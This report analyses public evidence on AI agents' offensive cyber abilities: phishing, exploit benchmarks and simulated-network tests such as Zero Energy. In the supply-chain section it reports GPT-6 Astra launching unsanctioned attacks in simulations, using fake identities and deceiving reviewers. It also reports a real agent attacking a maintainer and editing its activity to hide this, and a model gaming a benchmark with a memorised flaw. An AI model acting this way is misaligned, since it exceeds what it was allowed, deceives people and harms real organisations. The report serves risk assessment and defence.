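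A click is only one step towards a foothold. The email has to get past the organisation's filters. After the click, the victim usually has to enter a password or run a file, and the attacker may then face a second login check. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that earlier research concentrated on the messages and paid little attention to the fake websites where victims enter their details. An organisation can make a stolen password useless by requiring staff to log in with a physical security key. A 54% click rate could therefore lead to many footholds at one organisation and none at another.

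### Getting in through a supplier

An attacker can avoid many of a target's defences by corrupting something the target already trusts, as the SolarWinds attackers did with a software update. Open-source software offers another way in, because many companies build products from it and anyone can propose changes to the code. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test of whether AI models would attempt such attacks without being told to. AISI designed the test after several incidents in which agents attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations, including AISI's own incident in July and one involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each run gave the model a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed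 to solve, along with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other AI models wrote every response the tested model received, including those from the maintainers. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and in a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.5 never did. Typically, Astra chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit it. Sometimes it made harmless contributions first to build trust, or used other false accounts to post supportive comments. In some runs, it argued against reviewers who had correctly identified the danger.

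OpenAI's system card, first published three weeks earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The two figures may come from different sets of scenarios or different definitions of an attack. Constantin reports that in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, stating more clearly what was off limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

An intelligence service would tell its agent to attack, so how often a model attacks unprompted matters less to it than Astra's ability to think of this route and carry out the steps in a sensible order. The simulation doesn't show whether real maintainers would be fooled.

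In the July incident, an agent tried the same trick on a real maintainer and failed. AISI found that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had first researched the project's maintainers. When somebody challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents' unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, while a patient attacker could spend months earning a maintainer's trust.

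### Insiders and physical access

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an AI system can recruit an insider or gain physical access to a building. Both are on RAND's list of attack methods.

The July incident is a partial exception, because the agent pressured a maintainer who could approve code. But the agent tried to deceive the maintainer, whereas a recruiter needs someone who knowingly cooperates. The student accounts in the ARTEMIS trial gave contestants some of an insider's access without anyone being recruited.

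The phishing results are a poor guide to recruitment. Clicking on a link seems harmless to the victim, whereas an employee who agrees to spy risks dismissal and prison. An AI system might help identify people with money troubles or a grudge and write the first messages, but nobody has published a measurement of how well that would work. Entering a building also requires a person to go there. These gaps matter most for the best-protected sites, which have so few connections to the outside that a human accomplice may be the most practical way in.

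### From careless victims to careful ones

Real attackers have meanwhile been using AI on the easier routes. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used programs written for authorised security testing, in which AI agents operate common hacking tools. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, relays that they tried one internet-facing system after another. Some attacks caused outages, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

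The attacks exploited old weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that the tools gave attackers "no new capability", although they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin also cites an FBI warning that both state-sponsored groups and criminals were using Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

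The NCSC called this activity noisy, and it may have missed quieter break-ins. Attackers also have no reason to use a valuable new exploit where an old flaw will do. Their use of familiar weaknesses is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing better.

Success against careless organisations can also overstate an attacker's chances against a chosen target. If an attacker's tools can get into one organisation in a hundred, an attacker who tries 5,000 will get into about 50, which looks impressive. But a spy usually needs to get into a particular organisation, and the chance of that may be 1% or lower.

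Persistence can turn a small chance of getting in into a large one. If changes at the target gave the spy a fresh, independent 1% chance every week, the chance of getting in at least once over two years would be about 65%. The figures are invented and real chances are not independent, but the example shows why cheap, continuous searching could matter even against a fairly careful organisation. Rob Joyce made a similar point about persistence. Repeated attempts are also noisy, however, so an organisation that investigates its alerts has two years to notice them.

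Large organisations also tend to be careful in some places and careless in others. The university in the ARTEMIS trial scanned its machines for flaws every month, had strict rules on patching and required intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. Each of the ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or an administrator's powers. AI agents' success against careless victims is a warning for an organisation like that, because the agents are good at finding forgotten machines. Another NCSC post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, extends the warning to "all organisations".

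The inference is much weaker for an organisation that has dealt with its forgotten machines, unused accounts and late patches. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but none of its successes were against targets that Irregular considered fully hardened. Zero Energy, the hardened network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), does not test getting in from outside, because the agents started inside it.

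## What do public results show about finding and exploiting unknown software flaws?

AI agents can find unreported flaws in widely used software and turn some of them into working exploits without human direction. Scores on public tests of these abilities rose steeply during 2026. There is less evidence that agents can do this with products that have every protection switched on, where an attacker usually needs several flaws at once.

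### From a flaw to a usable exploit

Most software flaws are no use to an attacker. Someone has to find a flaw, by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it misbehaves, and then show that it matters. They usually do this with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and often crashes the program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) explains that this shows only that someone can reach the flaw, not that they could do harm with it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* adds that the faulty code may not run in the product as people use it, or that an outsider's input may never reach that code.

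To turn a crash into an exploit, an attacker has to control how the program goes wrong. That usually means finding a way to read parts of the program's memory, then to change them, and finally to make the program run the attacker's own code. The exploit also has to work reliably. Programs arrange their memory differently each time they start, so an exploit that worked once may only cause a crash the next time. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which is why reliability matters so much in exploits that people buy and sell.

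Attacking software with several layers of protection takes more than one exploit. In Chrome, an engine called V8 runs a web page's code and keeps the page's data behind an inner barrier. The browser also confines the whole process that handles the page in a second enclosure, or sandbox, and the operating system limits what the browser can do. An attacker may need a separate flaw for each layer, and the resulting exploit chain works only if every exploit in it works. If three exploits each work 80% of the time, the chain works about half the time.

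### Which steps the tests score

*CyberGym* is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write a proof of concept that triggers the flaw.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides the route from a flaw to full control into 16 graded capabilities, which automatic checks verify without an AI judge. The agent gets a description of the flaw, along with the fix, which shows where the mistake was. V8's usual protections stay on, but the engine runs without the rest of the browser.

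*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent one step later, with an input that already triggers the flaw. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the operating system's core). The agent succeeds only if it runs code it should not be able to run and retrieves a hidden value. AI judges then check that it used the intended flaw. Testers can switch common protections on or off, and the main results come from runs with them off.

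FrontierCyber is the only one of the four that starts without a known flaw in most of its tasks.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Steps scored |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Code and a description of a known flaw | Proof of concept |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and its fix | Proof of concept; control; some reliability; V8's inner wall |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Control; some layers if protections are on |
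| FrontierCyber | A real product and a goal | Finding, proof and control; layers that the testers leave on |

### The mark set by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected partners in April 2026, was the first model to do well on the harder tests. In ExploitBench's main runs, which allowed three tries per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws. It gained some control over memory inside V8's inner wall with 35, got past the wall with 21, and ran its own code with 18. GPT-5.5 was the only publicly released model to get past the wall in those runs. It triggered 27 flaws, gained some control over memory inside the wall with 13, got past the wall with 2, and ran its own code with none.

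A test that only measured whether the two models could cause a crash would have made them look fairly similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that older benchmarks had made them look similar, with both models scoring close to the maximum. The newer tests showed a large gap in their ability to write exploits.

Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the records of the runs and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder. For one flaw, the published exploits had worked only some of the time, but the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the model's approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

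The runs weren't expensive. Lee and Brumley report an average cost of $204 per run, so 123 runs would have cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw the model fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits one of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use.

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%) with a limit of two hours per task, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Common protections stopped most of these exploits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with the protections switched on, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Mythos Preview solved more tasks when the researchers allowed six hours, and it was still solving new ones at the end.

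In another 69 tasks, the model retrieved the hidden value by exploiting a flaw other than the one assigned. It may have remembered some of these flaws from old versions of the software. In other tasks, agents noticed a more useful mistake near the assigned one or searched the code for a new way in. ExploitGym gives no credit for these successes, although they would be just as useful to an attacker.

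These results marked a large change within a few months. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous top Anthropic model in these comparisons, solved 15 ExploitGym tasks. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, it had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's tests.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results, with its previous model and one of Anthropic's for comparison.

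| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |

OpenAI's ExploitBench score gives full marks for a flaw if at least one of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, and partial marks for lesser progress. Astra's score of 100% therefore means that it ran its own code at least once in all 41 tasks, while Mythos Preview did so in 18 with three attempts.

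The ExploitGym figure is harder to compare with the spring results because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and set no time limit. If OpenAI followed the benchmark's default, the protections were off, and Astra's score would probably be much lower with them on.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better at this work than Opus 5. OpenAI lists a score of 30.4% on ExploitGym for Mythos 5.1, level with Sol, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench too. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested on a simulated network in December, is probably at least as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, so the September scores are best read as a minimum for what newer models can do.

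The testers switched off safeguards that ordinary users face. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit. The scores are evidence of what the models can do without those safeguards, and a spy with only an ordinary customer account would get less from the models.

### What the drop on fresh flaws means

ExploitBench's flaws had been public long enough for descriptions of them, and sometimes exploits, to end up in Astra's training data. OpenAI warned that this may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In one example it gave, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its code. A model can earn full marks this way because ExploitBench checks what an exploit can do, not which flaw it uses.

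OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%. Its earlier reliance on memory may not fully explain the drop, because the new version also includes attacks on official Chrome releases, which are harder targets than the engine alone. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

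The scoring may differ too. Neither 39% nor 5.5% of 20 is a whole number, so OpenAI probably averaged over repeated attempts instead of counting the best of five. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the best-of-five score would be about 92%. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so the true score would be lower, but it could still be well above 39%.

The perfect score is therefore poor evidence of how Astra handles a flaw it has never seen, though these numbers don't show how much of the drop is due to memory. The 39% is a better guide, and it is also relevant to attacks on victims who are slow to install fixes. Astra's lead over Sol was wider on the new flaws (39% to 5.5%) than on the old ones (100% to 78.5%). Sol's score on the new flaws rose to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit that had cut its runs short.

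Both versions of ExploitBench start with a known flaw, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also found two zero-days during the newer test and used them "as part of an exploit chain". OpenAI has not said whether the two flaws worked together or gave access to different layers. Astra could not have memorised the flaws, because nobody had reported them.

Another of OpenAI's internal tests involves 22 pieces of software similar to what the company uses to run programs, read files and control network traffic. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the 22, and Sol broke into one.

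### FrontierCyber's real products

OpenAI's tests of unknown flaws cover only a few kinds of software. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real products, including phones, routers and databases. Irregular plants no flaws in these products and does not know a solution in advance. It gives the agent a fixed starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file or taking control of a server. The agent proves success by retrieving a value it could get only by defeating the product's security.

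Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges use old versions of a product with known flaws that the agent has to work out how to exploit, so Astra's score does not mean it found 86 zero-days. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the test, which it considers essential because challenges get easier as flaws become public and harder as makers fix them.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
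|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. Irregular forecasts each challenge's difficulty level before any model has tried it, based on factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how strong the protections are. These results suggest that the forecasts do not separate medium from hard very well.

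The elite result is also limited evidence, because there were only seven such challenges. A model that could solve a third of challenges like these would still have about a 6% chance of failing all seven. The result does suggest that Astra cannot solve them routinely.

Nobody planted flaws in these products, so some of the 140 unsolved challenges may have involved products with no flaw that would achieve the goal. A human team might have failed on them too, so they don't show a fixed limit on Astra's ability. Comparing two models on the same challenges is more informative than either model's percentage solved.

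### How a real zero-day can fall short of an attack

Irregular reports that in one challenge, Astra found an unknown flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own code inside the affected process. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge.

The AI model did find and exploit a zero-day in a popular browser. If a spy put the exploit on a web page and got an official to open it, the browser's sandbox, with ordinary settings, would still confine the spy's code to the process handling that page. To reach the official's files, the spy would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and perhaps a third to gain more control over the computer.

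Testers have good reasons to remove a layer of defense: it lets them measure one skill at a time, and a model that can defeat one layer today may soon defeat two. But the result then applies only to that configuration, and readers can't tell from the total of 86 alone how many other successes depended on a similar change.

The other flaws Astra found varied in how close they came to a usable attack. One was in a widely used open-source database, including its latest release. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could use this flaw to run commands and read the data the database program could access, which makes it a serious threat to any organisation that leaves such a server exposed. Another flaw let a phone app with permission to read text messages also alter or delete them. To use it, an attacker would first have to get an app with that permission onto the phone.

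### Can Astra break a fully hardened product?

OpenAI's experts reported a result that seems to contradict Irregular's conclusion that Astra had not broken any fully hardened target. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber capability as "Critical".

The experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, it had an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the public product's protections. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra took up to 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the machine.

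Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI gave Astra the products' source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI described the standard public version of a browser, which has strong protections but is also what ordinary people install. Irregular has not published a definition of "fully hardened" that would show whether this browser qualifies.

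OpenAI's result is more striking, but outsiders cannot check much of it because the company has withheld the products' names and the exploit details. OpenAI described one success against a browser and one against an operating system. These show that Astra can sometimes build a full exploit chain when it has plenty of time and help, but not how often it would succeed across many such products.

### What this is worth to an attacker

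One reason to take these results seriously is that few people can write a browser exploit. Mythos Preview's $1,400 per exploit can't be fairly compared with RAND's figure of $500,000 for a browser exploit, because the model started from known flaws and attacked only the engine. Even so, Cheng and colleagues expect exploit writing to require much less expertise as models this capable become common.

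A plentiful supply of exploits could also change which targets attackers use them on. An exploit becomes much less useful once a defender notices it and the software's maker issues a fix, so a careful attacker saves the best ones for important targets. An attacker who can replace an exploit within days can risk losing it on a less important target.

The tests give a model several attempts, or let it crash a program hundreds of times while it works. This is realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the product, because they can do the same in private without the target ever knowing about the failures.

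That argument assumes the attacker has a copy of the software. The tests use products that anyone can download or buy, and they give the agent the exact version. A real attacker has to find out what the target runs and how its staff have set it up. Irregular notes that one extra service or changed setting can open or close a route, and Wang and colleagues say that a different configuration of the Linux kernel may require a different exploit. For common software, a state can buy the product and try the likeliest settings. It cannot do that with a program that an organisation wrote for itself, unless it first steals a copy.

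Having no source code is less of an obstacle. In SRE-Bench, another test that OpenAI used, models must work out how programs function without seeing their source code. Astra solved 88% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99% within four attempts. The programs were private, so Astra could not have remembered them, but the 262 tasks used only 19 programs.

The tests provide much less evidence about an attacker who gets one try. ExploitBench comes closest to testing this, because an exploit must work in three rounds, each with the memory arranged differently. However, it allows unlimited submissions. An exploit that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three rounds, but over ten submissions it has about a 74% chance of passing at least once. ExploitGym lets the agent reset the target and start again, and some exploits that beat the protections relied partly on repeated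 guessing. Against a live target, each wrong guess might crash a program that somebody is monitoring.

None of these scores includes a penalty for being noticed. Irregular says it could add challenges in which the agent must avoid setting off alerts. Until someone publishes such results, the exploit scores are most informative about organisations that run common products with ordinary settings and do not investigate crashes closely.

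## What do simulated networks show about moving through an organisation?

Starting from inside a simulated company network with no active defenders, the best AI agents can take control of its most valuable systems without human help. In April 2026 they did this in fewer than half of their attempts on a small, weakly defended network. By November a newer model had succeeded in every attempt on a network that specialists had built to resist attack, although a setup error made the task easier.

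A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to only one machine. Moving on to other machines, often many in a row, requires an agent to keep track of what it has found and recognise when a promising route has failed. Short puzzles barely test these skills, so evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges.

### How testers build and score a range

A range consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real hardware. Testers connect them the way a company connects its computers and fill them with software, accounts, files and passwords. The agent starts with control of one machine and has to reach a goal, such as taking over a particular server. Testers reset the network between runs so every attempt starts from the same position.

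In many ranges the testers also plan the attack in advance. AISI arranged the weaknesses in its earlier ranges into a chain, so that solving one problem lets the agent attempt the next. Because the route is planned, AISI can score an agent simply by counting the steps it completes. It averages the count over several runs and compares it with the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the model used. The count shows how far an agent got but not why it stopped. AISI notes that the agent may lack the hacking skill for one step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

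When designers plant a route through a simulated network, they know one exists, but it relies on weaknesses they already understand. An agent's success also doesn't show how often such routes exist in real networks. Designers can instead make the network as secure as possible, plant nothing and see what the agent finds. If the agent succeeds, it has found a route that the designers missed or failed to close. Failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no route, and the testers have no list of steps for measuring partial progress.

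### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, with a planted route of 32 steps. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. Its score was two of ten according to gentic.news and three of ten according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.

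AISI updated its results on 13 May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. A newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment). The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial ones, so we can learn little from that failure about its skill with industrial controls.

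| Range | Model | Reported | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. A model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily finish three runs in one set of ten and six in the next, so the rise from three to six may be partly luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

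AISI drew a narrow conclusion from the April result. It said Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had gained access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned to test this by building hardened ranges with monitoring software on each machine and defenders who respond in real time.

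### GPT-5.5 on eight other networks

*AgentCyberRange*, from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, tests similar skills on more networks. Its post-exploitation tasks, which cover what an attacker does after gaining a foothold, use eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent cannot contact every machine directly, so it must go through some to reach others. Some services have no exploitable flaw, as in a real company, and some of the networks contain defensive software or honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders.

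GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best of the six AI systems tested, solving 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. The benchmark can give an agent only the address of its entry point, add a map of the network, or add specific known flaws and other hints. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5 solved 46.3%. It still failed more than half of the tasks, so not knowing where to look was only part of its difficulty.

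The systems often failed partway through a series of steps, and their results varied from one run to the next. They also set off honeypots and left warning signs for defenders. But they altered their attack code to get past defensive software, and they found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

The 31.7% and GPT-5.5's two or three successes in ten on The Last Ones measure different things. AISI counted runs in which the model completed the whole attack, whereas *AgentCyberRange* counts individual tasks, so a system could score 31.7% without fully taking over any of the eight networks. These networks seem to have been harder for GPT-5.5 than The Last Ones, which is a reason not to generalise from The Last Ones alone. But GPT-5.5 was released in April, and its score is weak evidence of what the models released since September could do.

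### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's attempt at a much harder range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not deliberately build in an attack route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

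*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) is the fullest press account of the technical report. The simulated company has three separate Windows domains, one for office work, one for managing the network and one for research. Each domain is a group of machines and accounts with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the office computers should not automatically control the research ones.

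Administrators also have a dedicated workstation, so an intruder on an ordinary machine is less likely to capture their passwords. Internal traffic is encrypted or carries digital signatures that reveal tampering. Endpoint protection software runs automatically on each machine, looking for and blocking suspicious activity.

The agent started on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network, but it had no username or password for any of the domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and it had to prove it had done so by retrieving a secret value belonging to the domain's main administrator account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond the goal and switched off internet access.

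| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the testing infrastructure ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so it solved a harder network within the 100 million tokens that AISI had allowed per run on The Last Ones.

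Some press coverage contrasted the five hours of the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. It does not show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy despite doing well on shorter tasks. It averaged 94% on a separate set of network-attack challenges from Irregular, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. That small gap widened to none versus all on a whole network, though AISI notes that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

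### Original research by the models

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the range's systems worked, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Each of those contained a planted route, which gave agents less reason to work this way, so earlier models may have had some of the same ability without needing to use it.

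The models did more than follow an attack path that somebody had set up for them, and the result surprised the people who built the range. Experts had reviewed its security, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve attempts also suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. But repeated runs on one network cannot show how many other networks the model could break. AISI would need several hardened ranges, each with different mistakes, to measure that.

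### A head start inside the network

AISI made a mistake of its own in Zero Energy. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but Zorz reports that a wrong setting in the range's router let them reach protected internal services straight away, including the servers that control logins for the domains.

Zero Energy therefore tests assumed compromise, in which the attacker can already reach the inside of the network. Companies deliberately run tests like this because they expect someone to click on a malicious link eventually, and they want to know what an intruder could do next. Despite the error, the agents had to defeat the internal protections without a password to reach the goal. But the error means the range cannot show whether they could have got in from outside.

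The error may also have shortened the route through the network, since an agent that can contact the login servers from the start may have less need to move through one domain to reach another. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence that the Astra models can defeat carefully configured Windows systems than that they can move through an organisation machine by machine.

Real networks also contain wrong settings, so a run that exploits one still counts as a success. But all 23 successful runs may have depended on this mistake, and attacks on a network without it might have taken longer or failed.

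AISI plans to separate these possibilities. According to Thesis9, the next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model succeeds from the foothold but fails from outside, the outer defences stopped it. AISI also intends to test models from other developers on Zero Energy, which would show whether OpenAI's models are unusual.

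### Other things that made the test easier

The agents probably benefited more from having no one respond to them than from any other simplification. The endpoint protection could block a suspicious program, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or cancelled stolen passwords. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team almost two working shifts to notice something. Whether a team would have done so depends on how much detectable activity the agents produced and whether they could have produced less if necessary, which few tests measure.

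AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections called virtualization-based security because they did not work well on the simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets where an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot easily read them. Turning off these protections made the network weaker than the same design would be on real hardware. How much weaker depends on whether the agents' routes relied on stealing such secrets.

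The machines had only security updates released before September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Many ordinary companies are further behind, but a ministry or laboratory that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services should not be, so this gap matters more for the targets a state would find hardest.

The goal was also narrow. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research domain, but they did not have to identify the valuable documents, copy them out unnoticed or keep their access for another month. Gaining that control is still a serious achievement, because an intruder who has it could probably read most of what the domain holds.

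### Differences that could go either way

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as in the exploit tests. OpenAI released the public version with tighter safeguards and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access, so the results are a less reliable guide to what an attacker could do with that version than with a similar model without safeguards. A state might train such a model, steal one or wait for one that anybody can download.

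The simulated company was small, ran everything on its own premises and had no real users, so the agents had less to search and fewer systems to understand. But it also lacked some of the easiest ways through a real company, such as a forgotten server, a password left in a shared document or an employee who approves a false login request. AISI acknowledges that such a network is unusual today, since most organisations rely on outside cloud services to check who is logging in. An agent that is good at attacking Windows domains may be better or worse at attacking those services.

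### Help that a state could add

Other features of the test made it harder than a real attack. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools, and no human expert helped them. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that human guidance, better software around the model or a larger budget could improve the results.

An intelligence service could supply all three. An experienced operator might recognise a dead end hours before the agent does, or tell it to avoid a method that the target is likely to notice. AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Zero Energy may therefore understate what skilled people could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it overstates what the model could do alone against a network with an alert security team.

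### Is this a "Critical" capability?

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

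Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. The models received only a goal and did original research to reach it. The network was hardened in the sense that it followed many standard defensive practices and had passed an expert review. The attack fits "end-to-end" least well, because it began inside the network and ended before any theft.

The rating can still be a reasonable precaution, because a developer deciding how tightly to control a model has good reason to act before anyone has demonstrated a complete campaign. But estimating whether the model could steal from a particular laboratory requires evidence about the parts that haven't been demonstrated.

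### How many real networks could fall?

The NCSC published an assessment by Peter Haigh on the same day that AISI published its results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the assessment's central judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British enterprise networks. The NCSC was thinking particularly of networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic precautions, or its own more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework.

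The NCSC gave no figure for the proportion, and its wording would fit anything from one network in 20 to half of them. It also said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and that such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection only helps if the organisation can respond before the intruder finishes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have taken no more than a single night.

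These statements are cautious, but the NCSC has access to more than one test. It handles reports of real attacks and is part of an intelligence agency, so its judgement may draw on evidence it cannot publish. Outsiders can check only the evidence from Zero Energy, which supports the judgement fairly well for companies with weak protection and nobody monitoring their networks at night. Those networks usually have more flaws than AISI's range, but they are often larger and messier.

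More attackers will probably be able to try this. The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. AISI had earlier found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if that gap held, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027.

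That forecast assumes a large jump in open-weight models' abilities. The strongest open-weight model in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI warned that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden advances that began with Mythos Preview.

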